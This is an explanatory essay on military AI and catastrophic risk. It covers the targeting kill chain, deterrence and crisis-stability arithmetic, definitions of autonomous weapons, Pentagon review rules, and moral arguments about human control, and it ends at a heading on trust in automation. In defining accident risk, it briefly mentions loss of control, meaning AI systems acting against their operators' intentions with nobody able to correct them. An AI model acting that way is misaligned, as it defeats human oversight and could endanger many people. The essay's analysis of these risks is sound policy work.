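# Military AI and catastrophic risk, including autonomous weapons, human control and AI developers' defence work

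## Military AI and what it means to raise or lower catastrophic risk

Military AI is software that armed forces use for work once thought to need human intelligence, such as recognising a tank in a photograph, planning a convoy or steering a drone onto its target. Armed forces used such automation well before the present AI boom. Torpedoes in the Second World War homed in on the sound of ships, and American planners in the first Gulf War scheduled transport with a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, claimed the program alone had paid back thirty years of investment in AI.

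The pace picked up in 2017. That year the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which trained neural networks to pick out objects in surveillance data, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. By September 2026, the Pentagon's portal for commercial chatbots had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

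People who accept all of this still disagree about whether military AI makes a nuclear war, a mass-casualty war or a loss of control over AI more likely. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people have different systems in mind, measure harm differently, or compare the present course with different alternatives.

### Four kinds of military AI

Office and logistics tools are the most common kind of military AI and get the least attention. On the Pentagon's portal, GenAI.mil, staff can use versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the ChatGPT version is for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms. Closer to the fighting, technicians worked alongside US Transportation Command staff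 to build dozens of prototype apps during the 2026 war with Iran, as Vincent (2026) describes in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. Such tools could lead to a catastrophe only indirectly, though Maas and colleagues do not rule this out.

A decision-support system gives people assessments, targets or options but does not itself use force. The best-known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, the successor to Project Maven. It merges intelligence from many sources for commanders and greatly speeds up targeting. US forces relied on it in the Iran war, and the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

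Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Dozens of countries protect their warships with close-in weapon systems, automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles as a last defence. Israel's Harpy drone circles an area searching for enemy radars. Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed weapon systems able to engage targets without an operator's involvement, and note that the number has grown substantially since.

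The last kind is tied to nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications, people and procedures a state uses to detect a nuclear attack and to order and launch its own weapons. American early-warning systems already detect and track possible missile launches semi-automatically, and human operators then interpret the signals. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it was a missile, and so reduce false tracks.

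Specialists worry most about AI in nuclear command. Garcia, in *AI in military decision-making*, calls it the gravest risk of all, and Maas and colleagues give it a much higher catastrophic potential than autonomous weapons on their own. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that the integration has begun but the safeguards for it do not yet exist.

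These categories classify uses, so one product can fall under several. Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley*, a report by Edwards (2026) on the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. A tool that serves nuclear weapons can still be a logistics tool. For example, the US Air Force wants an AI interface to the 60 or so disconnected data systems that complicate maintenance of its Minuteman III nuclear missiles, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*.

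Some projects are hard to classify. In *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Peck (2026) reports on a search for software that would sort out the confusion of missile defence, and Agahi discusses the same project as a possible part of nuclear warning. An outsider can therefore learn little from a label such as "missile defence" or "maintenance" about how dangerous a system is. That depends on which decision relies on the system's output and how long people have to check the output first.

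### From detecting a target to attacking it

US forces use the term "kill chain" for the sequence that leads to an attack, and they commonly divide it into six steps. Suppose the target is a mobile rocket launcher near a village.

1. **Find.** A drone or satellite records something that might be a launcher. Software enters here by scanning far more imagery than analysts could watch. Project Maven began with this task, using neural networks to recognise and classify targets, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper by a Harvard study group.
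2. **Fix.** Analysts establish what the object is and exactly where it stands. Software can merge the image with other sources, much as Ukraine combined commercial satellite pictures with classified intelligence to locate Russian troops around Kherson.
3. **Track.** The launcher drives off, and someone or something has to keep hold of it. Software can match the same vehicle from one sensor to the next.
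4. **Target.** Staff consider whether an attack would be lawful and worthwhile, which weapon suits it and who else might die, and a commander decides. AI enters here with lists, rankings and options. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes one such tool.
5. **Engage.** A crew fires the weapon and it travels to the target. AI can play a part even when a person pulls the trigger. In November 2020 an operator more than 1,000 miles away killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a remote-controlled machine gun, and AI reportedly corrected for a signal delay of more than a second and a half.
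6. **Assess.** Analysts compare images from before and after and decide whether to strike again. Software can make the comparison, and the result feeds the next round.

A decision-support system can perform most of the first four steps, but people still approve the attack and carry it out. With an autonomous weapon, a person switches it on and the machine does the rest, including the attack. The difference is large in principle, but it shrinks in practice when the commander has a few seconds to look at a screen and knows nothing about the launcher beyond what the software shows there.

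Errors also build up along the chain. In a hypothetical case where software classifies, locates and tracks objects with 95% accuracy at each step, and the errors are independent, only about 86% of the targets that reach the commander are what and where the screen shows (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). A good score on one step is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the whole attack will be.

Speed also affects the opponent. When one army completes the six steps in minutes rather than hours, the other has less time to work out what is happening and respond without force.

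### Escalation, deterrence and crisis stability

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, as when airstrikes follow artillery fire, or the fighting spreads to new territory or draws in new states. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a conflict in May 2025 between India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, escalated within days to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. Governments often escalate on purpose, to make the other side back down. Escalation is inadvertent when neither side sought it. For example, one side might bomb a radar as part of an ordinary air campaign, while the other relies on that radar for warning of a nuclear attack and concludes that a much worse attack is coming.

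Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker's expected losses exceed its expected gains. Suppose a government values an island at 10 units and sees a 30% chance that seizing it would bring a response inflicting losses of 50 units. The expected loss is 15, so the government leaves the island alone. Now suppose its generals trust a new AI system to find and destroy most of the defender's forces early, and they put the chance of an effective response at 15%. The expected loss falls to 7.5 and the attack looks worthwhile. Deterrence depends on what the would-be attacker believes, so it can fail even though the defender's forces have not changed and the generals may be wrong about the software.

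Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. States protect it by hiding missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers.

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. It depends on how much striking first would reduce a side's losses and how strongly that side suspects an attack. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 units if the enemy strikes first and 90 if it strikes first itself, because enough enemy missiles would survive to do nearly as much damage. Striking first then makes sense only if the government is more than 90% sure that an attack is coming. If better targeting would let it destroy most of those missiles and cut its losses from 90 to 40, striking first makes sense once it is more than 40% sure. The enemy can make the same calculation,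 which gives each side a further reason to suspect the other.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, similarly argues that war can still happen in a stable situation, but only because at least one side deliberately chooses it, never because a government feels it must shoot before it is too late.

AI can raise or lower the risk of a first strike. Surveillance that finds hidden launchers makes a first strike more attractive, while accurate warning keeps a government from suspecting an attack that is not coming. The same satellites and software may have both effects.

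### Catastrophic risk and smaller-scale harm

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of an outcome that kills a large share of humanity or does lasting damage to civilisation, such as a large nuclear war. Researchers set different thresholds. Maas and colleagues count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least one million people across several regions of the world within a few years. They chose that figure as a middle point in the range given by Bostrom and Ćirković's influential earlier definition, under which 10,000 deaths might not qualify and 10 million would.

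One million people is about one in 8,000 of those now alive, so "a large share of humanity" is a much higher threshold. Estimates that use different thresholds are hard to compare, since a long conventional war between great powers could easily pass the lower one and fall well short of the higher one. Maas and colleagues used the lower threshold and still concluded that autonomous weapons alone were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term.

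Unlawful or mistaken killing on a smaller scale is a separate concern from catastrophic risk. On February 28, 2026, during the US–Israeli war against Iran, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Agahi. Such deaths are reason enough to restrict a weapon or practice, whatever the effect on the risk of nuclear war.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. The Belfer Center group expects AI to reduce the misidentification of targets, and it describes systems that look for civilians near a target and can pause an attack. It also warns that relying too heavily on AI for decisions could lead to unintended clashes and unpredictable escalation. Both claims may be true, in which case a war would kill fewer bystanders per strike but be harder to stop. The measures can also move together, because a mistaken strike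 that kills the wrong people can itself set off escalation. A critic who points to civilian deaths and a general who points to deterrence may both be right and still not have addressed each other's argument.

### Breaking the risk into factors

A rough formula keeps the arguments about catastrophe apart:

yearly risk = serious crises per year × chance that a crisis becomes war × chance that the war turns catastrophic + risk from accidents outside a crisis

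A serious crisis is a confrontation in which the governments involved regard war as a real prospect. The India–Pakistan conflict of 2025 was a crisis that became a war but stopped short of catastrophe. The accident term covers events that can start without a crisis, including a false alarm when tensions are low, an unauthorised launch or a peacetime loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can correct them.

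The numbers in this example are purely illustrative and leave out accidents for now. With one serious crisis every five years (0.2 a year), a 5% chance that a crisis becomes war and a 10% chance that the war turns catastrophic, the yearly risk is 0.2 × 5% × 10% = 0.1%. In both cases below, armed forces adopt AI, and better information helps leaders settle more crises peacefully, so the chance that a crisis becomes war falls to 4%. The cases differ in what happens once a war has begun.

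| Illustrative case | Crises per year | Crisis becomes war | War turns catastrophic | Risk per year | Risk over 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.2 | 5% | 10% | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| AI makes wars rarer but harder to contain | 0.2 | 4% | 15% | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| AI makes wars rarer and easier to contain | 0.2 | 4% | 8% | 0.064% | 3.2% |

The same improvement in peacetime judgement goes with a higher total in one case and a much lower total in the other. Because the factors multiply, a 25% rise in one cancels a 20% fall in another (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Evidence that AI makes wars less frequent, or that it makes them harder to contain, is therefore not enough on its own to show whether AI makes the world safer.

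The accident term adds to the total instead of multiplying it. If accidents contribute 0.01% a year, a system that doubles that contribution adds as much risk as one that raises the chance of a war turning catastrophic from 10% to 11%. The increase is small, but it would persist through decades without a crisis.

The factors are not independent either. Suppose that AI-equipped forces deter minor provocations and halve the number of crises to 0.1 a year. The remaining crises may be those over which governments are ready to fight, so the chance that a crisis becomes war might rise from 5% to 8%. The yearly risk would then fall by a fifth, from 0.1% to 0.08%, rather than by half.

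Nobody has measured how AI changes these quantities. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concedes that it is too early to assess the use of AI in the nuclear domain empirically. It also argues that the effect may change over time. Users tend to trust a new technology too much at first and stop looking for its mistakes. Later, they may underestimate how well it works and ignore it when it is right. Evidence from the first years of a system's use could therefore overstate or understate its later effects.

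### Adopting alone, adopting together and taking part

Whether military AI raises catastrophic risk depends on the alternative it is compared with. People have at least three alternatives in mind, and they often switch between them within a single argument.

In one of them, a single state adopts military AI and its rival does not. Officials who warn against falling behind usually mean this. Graham reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". That objection applies to a proposal that the United States slow down alone, but not to a proposal that the United States and China slow down together.

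When both rivals adopt military AI, much of the advantage each hoped for cancels out, while faster operations and new kinds of error remain on both sides. Using the illustrative figures again, suppose that a cautious state adopts it alone. Its rival becomes less tempted to attack, so the chance that a crisis becomes war falls from 5% to 4%, and the yearly risk falls from 0.1% to 0.08%. The rival then adopts it too. The chance that a crisis becomes war returns to 5%, and because both sides now fight at a faster pace, the chance that a war turns catastrophic rises from 10% to 12%. The yearly risk is now 0.12%, higher than before either state adopted, even though the first state's adoption had lowered it. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind. With other numbers, joint adoption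 could lower the risk, for instance if both sides became better at recognising false alarms.

The remaining comparison is between a single developer taking part and staying out, when the state goes ahead regardless. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, insisted on contract terms that would bar the Pentagon from using its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes, and the dispute kept Claude off the GenAI.mil portal. Vincent reported that ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal on August 31, 2026.

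The effect of Anthropic's absence on catastrophic risk is thus the difference in risk between a military that uses Claude and one that uses a competitor's model. It depends on how reliable the substitutes are, what limits their makers accept, and whether one firm's refusal strengthens or weakens the terms other firms can get. The effect may be small even if that of military AI as a whole is large. A developer can consistently believe that the world would be safer if no state adopted military AI and that its own participation makes things slightly better. It can also consistently believe that its country needs the technology and that another company should supply it.

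## What autonomous weapons and meaningful human control are

People who agree on the rough idea of an autonomous weapon can still disagree about what it takes to "select" a target, which old and simple weapons the definition should exclude, and how far planning before launch counts as human control. The rules and moral objections that apply to a given drone depend on how they answer these questions.

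### Three definitions

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." The definition includes weapons that a supervisor can stop, and the directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not.

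The 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, had "human operator" where the 2023 text has only "operator". This does not change the meaning, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in upholding the laws of war, set out its own definition of autonomous weapons in a 2021 position paper. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radar signal. The user therefore does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the strike will happen. The definition does not require AI, because the ICRC is concerned with how little the user knows at launch, and the user can know as little about what a weapon with a crude sensor will strike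 as about one that uses a neural network.

A United Nations Group of Governmental Experts has worked on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. The group's working text of May 2025 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify and/or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks. The wording is provisional, and states have argued over nearly every part of it, including whether to include the word "lethal".

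Loose definitions also make sources seem to disagree about facts. Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 count that found dozens of autonomous weapons already in service, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development". Both statements can be true if the count includes the automatic defences that many navies have used for decades and the primer refers to newer, offensive systems.

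### Five hard cases

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC | UN group's 2025 text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ship's automatic gun defence | Autonomous, but usually exempt from senior review | Autonomous | Autonomous, if "lethal" covers a gun aimed at missiles |
| Landmine | Outside the directive | Rudimentary autonomous weapon | Depends on whether a pressure plate "identifies" anything |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
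| Drone that guides itself in the last seconds | Semi-autonomous | Usually not autonomous | Usually not autonomous, though "identify and/or select" leaves room for doubt |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Depends on how its users operated it | Depends on the same fact | Depends on the same fact |

The US Navy's Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun, detects an incoming missile by radar, calculates whether it threatens the ship, and fires. The crew can switch the automatic mode on and off, but nobody selects the individual missile, so all three definitions apply fairly easily. Few people object to the weapon, which fires at objects close to the ship when a human decision would often come too late.

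Landmines fit the ICRC's definition well, because a person lays the mine and someone else's weight sets it off at a time and place the person who laid it cannot know. The directive excludes them, along with cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles. Mines already have their own treaties, which is a practical reason for leaving them out. The exclusion is still awkward in principle, because a buried mine, which can kill a farmer years after the war has ended, leaves more to chance than most modern drones do.

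Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead and dives on the target it finds. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that it could already do this to radars in the early 1990s. Its users choose a region and a kind of signal, not a particular radar. A kind of signal is a type of target, so the Harpy is autonomous under the American definition too.

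After a Ukrainian pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, the drone's software can follow it for the last few seconds of flight if jamming cuts the radio link. The directive counts this as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, was somewhat harder to classify. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security, but the drones could identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision and keep flying without a signal.

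If smoke hides the marked vehicle and the software locks onto a different one, that is an "unintended engagement" under the directive, a failure that does not change the weapon's category. A drone designed to search for another vehicle of the same type would count as autonomous. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian munition of roughly that sort, the V2U, which reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets without an operator.

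The Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, became famous after a UN panel of experts reported to the Security Council in 2021 on the civil war in Libya. According to the panel, Tripoli government forces had pursued retreating troops and supply convoys in 2020 with drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", which were programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator. Many news stories presented this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon.

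Kargu-2 drones may have been used autonomously in Libya, but the public record does not establish it. The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 that had chosen its own target. A missing data link would not prove that the drone chose its target, because an operator can lock it onto one before the link is lost. STM, the manufacturer, disputes the description and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

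### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Congressional Research Service stresses that the United States has not banned autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The Department of Defense puts most autonomous weapons through two reviews by senior officials, but it does not require a person "in the loop". That phrase never appears in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

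The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development. They check that its design allows for human judgment and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check that it will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intends, and will stop or seek new instructions if it cannot. Test plans and a preliminary legal review must be ready.

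For the review before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research chief, and the reviewers look for results rather than plans. Tests must have shown how the system performs against a realistic enemy and that engineers can reprogram it quickly. Operators must have adequate training, someone must monitor the system for changes that could make it fail, and lawyers must finish their review. If a later version has substantially different algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, the process starts again.

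Some weapons skip these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised defences of bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised defences of uncrewed vehicles and ships;
- systems that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

The exempt defences may target only equipment, so an autonomous weapon meant to kill people needs approval, but no clause prohibits one. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Congress addressed that power in a provision on notification of waivers, listed in the AGORA legal database as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

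Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original 2012 policy, wrote in *Noteworthy* that the 2023 text was its first major update. According to the trade publication Breaking Defense, the policy grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a working group to guide officials, but set no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered this an inadequate answer to the ethical and legal concerns. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the text with Human Rights Watch, added that the policy binds only the Defense Department and so does not cover the CIA.

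Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. The Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, provides some indirect evidence from a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage and several were not weapons, so the survey does not show that any autonomous weapon escaped review. But it gives reason to doubt that the department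 has enough staff to enforce its written conditions.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. He also called for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct. The deadline passed on September 3, and no revised directive seems to have become public by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text is still the one to judge by.

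### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. The group introduced it in 2013 in a critique of British government policy on autonomous weapons. Roff and Moyes (2016), a briefing paper for Article 36, derived it from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second, which explains the word "meaningful", is that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is not really in control.

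Article 36 then listed what control requires. The technology must be predictable and reliable, and the user needs accurate information about the target area and how the weapon will behave there. There must also be someone able to act in time and someone accountable afterwards.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based a theory of such control on work on free will. In that work, people control their actions if the process that produces those actions responds to reasons and is their own. The theory sets two conditions for control over weapons.

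The tracking condition requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack rocket launchers, and one launcher stops beside an ambulance. The commander would want the drone to hold fire. The system tracks that reason if the drone holds fire because of the ambulance, but not if the drone recognises the launcher's shape and attacks anyway, even though its software worked as designed.

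The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. An untrained operator does not meet these requirements, and neither does an engineer who doesn't know that their software is used in a weapon. If nobody in the chain meets them, the weapon is not under meaningful human control, however well it performs.

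The theory explains how a person who can fire a weapon may still lack control over it, and how a weapon can remain under human control without a radio link. It is harder to use as a rule, because the minister, the commander and the programmer may have different reasons and somebody has to decide whose count. Tracking also comes in degrees. Software that recognises an ambulance may miss a white flag, and the theory gives an inspector no way to determine how many such failures are too many.

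The United States prefers another standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define it. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level varies with the setting in which the weapon operates. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the standard requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it.

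A frightened soldier spraying bullets at a doorway has complete manual control of the gun but is exercising very little judgment. The decision to launch a missile that nobody can recall, on the other hand, may have taken a week of careful work. The United States therefore argued in a 2018 paper for the UN group that the key issue was whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators.

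Critics reply that a military can call almost any level of judgment appropriate if it also decides what counts as appropriate. "Meaningful" is hardly more precise, and the same criticism applies to Britain's "appropriate human oversight", which the Australian Army's professional site The Cove presents alongside the American wording. The standards still differ in substance, because supporters of meaningful human control believe some minimum applies to every mission, while the American standard allows the level of human judgment to fall as far as circumstances seem to warrant.

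### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses a simpler scheme. A person is in the loop if they must approve each attack, like the pilot of a remotely flown drone who fires each missile. A person is on the loop if the weapon can attack without their approval but they can stop it, like an officer watching a ship's gun in automatic mode. A person is out of the loop if they can neither approve nor stop attacks, for example after launching a radar-hunting weapon that can't be recalled. The first two roughly match the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories.

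The labels describe how a weapon is used rather than the weapon itself. Just Security notes that the American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each target. In that case, a company setting or a military order puts the person in the loop, and another order could take them out of it. Jamming can also take a person out of the loop, because a supervisor whose link fails can no longer intervene.

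A person can also be in the loop and have no control. Suppose an officer receives 180 proposed targets in an hour, or one every 20 seconds. For each, the screen shows a dot on a map, a label and a confidence score, but the officer cannot see the underlying images. If the officer approves them all, a person has authorised every attack, but the outcome is the same as if the system had approved the targets automatically. Experiments can test how often people catch a machine's mistakes under better conditions.

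A commander can also exercise control before releasing the weapons. Suppose a commander plans to release radar-hunting drones, enough to attack everything they identify as an enemy radar. The search area contains one civilian radar per 50 square kilometres that could be mistaken for a military one, and the software misidentifies 5% of these. In an area of 100 square kilometres, the drones encounter two such radars and wrongly attack 0.1 on average. In an area of 2,500 square kilometres, they encounter 50 and wrongly attack 2.5 on average. The software is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the commander's choice of area. A time limit also helps, because fewer civilian ships can sail into the area before the search ends, and so does narrowing the list of signals that the drones may attack.

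Such limits only work while the commander's information is current. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected. The directive partly addresses this by requiring weapons to stop or seek new input when an attack no longer fits the operator's intentions, but the software would still have to recognise when that happens.

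### The responsibility gap

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) sets out the best-known moral argument against autonomous weapons, which concerns what happens after something goes wrong. Its example is an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered.

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The candidates are the people who designed the weapon, the officer who sent it, and the machine.
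3. The designers could not predict or control what an autonomous system would choose to do, and they may have warned the army of exactly that.
4. The officer's orders did not determine the machine's choice either, so blaming the officer is unfair.
5. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it, and holding it responsible makes no sense.
6. Nobody is therefore responsible, and using such weapons is wrong.

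Sparrow had in mind machines that learn and act for reasons of their own, so the argument has little force against a ship's gun. Its weakest step is the fourth, because people are often responsible for things they did not choose in detail. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, but is still to blame for taking the risk. An officer who releases a weapon knowing that nobody can predict what it will do has likewise acted recklessly. If the weapon had passed demanding tests and the officer took every reasonable care, a wrongful death may be an accident for which nobody deserves blame, as when a well-built bridge collapses.

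I think that reply succeeds as moral philosophy, but it leaves a legal problem. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and whether recklessness is enough depends on the crime and the court. So an officer can be to blame for an attack without being guilty of a war crime. Pentagon policy makes personnel responsible for the AI they use, but a court would still need proof of what a particular officer knew.

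### The argument from dignity

The objection from dignity would stand even if the machines never made a mistake. Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, pressed it in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, and the philosopher Peter Asaro made a related case in 2012. In outline it runs:

1. Human beings have a worth that forbids treating them as mere objects, even in war.
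2. Respecting that worth when taking a life requires a decision by someone who understands what death means and could choose mercy.
3. A machine understands neither. It compares sensor data with a profile.
4. Someone who dies by a machine's decision therefore suffers a wrong, even if the attack was lawful and accurate.

Ordinary war seems to fail the same test. An artillery crew shells a map reference, a bomber crew never sees the people below, and nobody considers whether a particular soldier should live. A defender of the test can answer that a person at least decided to fire at that place. But a person also decides to launch an autonomous weapon, and may know more about the target than the gunner did. The defender then has to condemn much of existing warfare too, or explain why letting a sensor determine which of two soldiers dies is worse than leaving it to where a shell happens to land.

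A machine that selects people by their appearance may seem worse than a shell because it classifies its targets and so reduces human beings to data. Many people share this intuition, but it is hard to turn into an argument that would persuade someone who doesn't. It also applies only to weapons that target people. The ICRC makes the same distinction, recommending a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people and limits on all others.

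### Arkin's case for the machines

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made a moral case for autonomous weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and related papers, comparing the machines with real soldiers rather than ideal ones.

1. Soldiers commit war crimes, often out of fear, anger, exhaustion or a wish for revenge.
2. A robot has none of these motives. It need not protect itself, so it can wait for certainty and even let the enemy shoot first.
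3. Engineers can build the laws of war into its software.
4. Robots could therefore, in some settings, obey those laws better than soldiers do, though not perfectly.
5. If so, using them would save innocent lives, and there is a moral reason to develop them.

Arkin supported the first premise with a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property needlessly. For the third premise, he designed an "ethical governor", a program that checks the robot's decision to fire before the robot can shoot. It blocks the shot if a prohibition applies, such as one on attacking near a hospital, if no order to attack covers the target, or if the expected harm to civilians outweighs the military value.

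Early critics argued that no program could tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or judge whether civilian deaths were proportionate to a military gain. Progress in AI has weakened this objection but not removed it. The Congressional Research Service quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who accepts that autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence but judged in 2026 that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones. An enemy will also try to fool the software, and we can't learn how well it would resist from the mistakes soldiers make in peacetime tests.

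A more lasting objection is that Arkin compares a robot with a soldier acting alone, when the same sensors and governor could help a soldier. A rifle sight or targeting program that warned of a nearby hospital, or refused to fire on it, would provide much of the benefit while still requiring a person to approve the shot. To justify full autonomy, Arkin's supporters need cases where the person makes the result worse or where there is no communications link to a person. Such cases probably exist, including in missile defence, but they are narrower than the argument first suggests.

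### Which arguments bear on catastrophe

The dignity argument concerns how each person dies, so it gives little guidance on how many people will die. It applies most clearly to a small drone that hunts individual soldiers, but such a drone might hardly affect the risk of nuclear war. An autonomous system that searched for an enemy's missile submarines could be far more dangerous, since it might threaten the enemy's ability to retaliate. A rule against targeting people might not cover that system, because it would target a vessel.

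Responsibility matters mainly for individual wrongs, but it can also affect the risk of catastrophe by changing officers' incentives. An officer who expects to be held responsible for a clash on a tense border has more reason to give an autonomous weapon a small search area and a short time limit than one who expects nobody to be blamed. This depends on punishing the smaller incidents that might lead to a major war, because the prospect of a trial after a nuclear exchange would hardly restrain anyone.

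Arkin's argument is about average behaviour, but robots that behave better on average can still have a worse worst case. Suppose that each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1% chance of making an unlawful attack on a given day, independently of the others. That gives an average of about ten such attacks a day. If they are replaced with 1,000 robots that share one piece of software, with a 0.5% daily chance of a fault that makes all of them attack wrongly at once, the average falls to five a day. By Arkin's measure, the robots are twice as good. But all 1,000 attacks happen on the same day, roughly once every 200 days. If the robots face the forces of a nuclear-armed rival, its leaders may well mistake the attacks for the start of an offensive.

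Human control addresses that danger most directly when it can limit how far a fault spreads. Strict limits on where and how long the weapons operate, different software in different units, and a way to halt all the units would each help. Having people approve every shot would help only if they had time to notice that something was wrong.

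## Whether human approval catches machine errors

Requiring a person to approve each attack prevents wrongful attacks only if that person can tell the machine's bad recommendations from its good ones. Psychologists have studied how well pilots and doctors do this with computer advice, but few experiments have used military tasks. The rest of the evidence comes from war, where investigators usually reconstruct decisions after people have died.

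### Too much trust and too little

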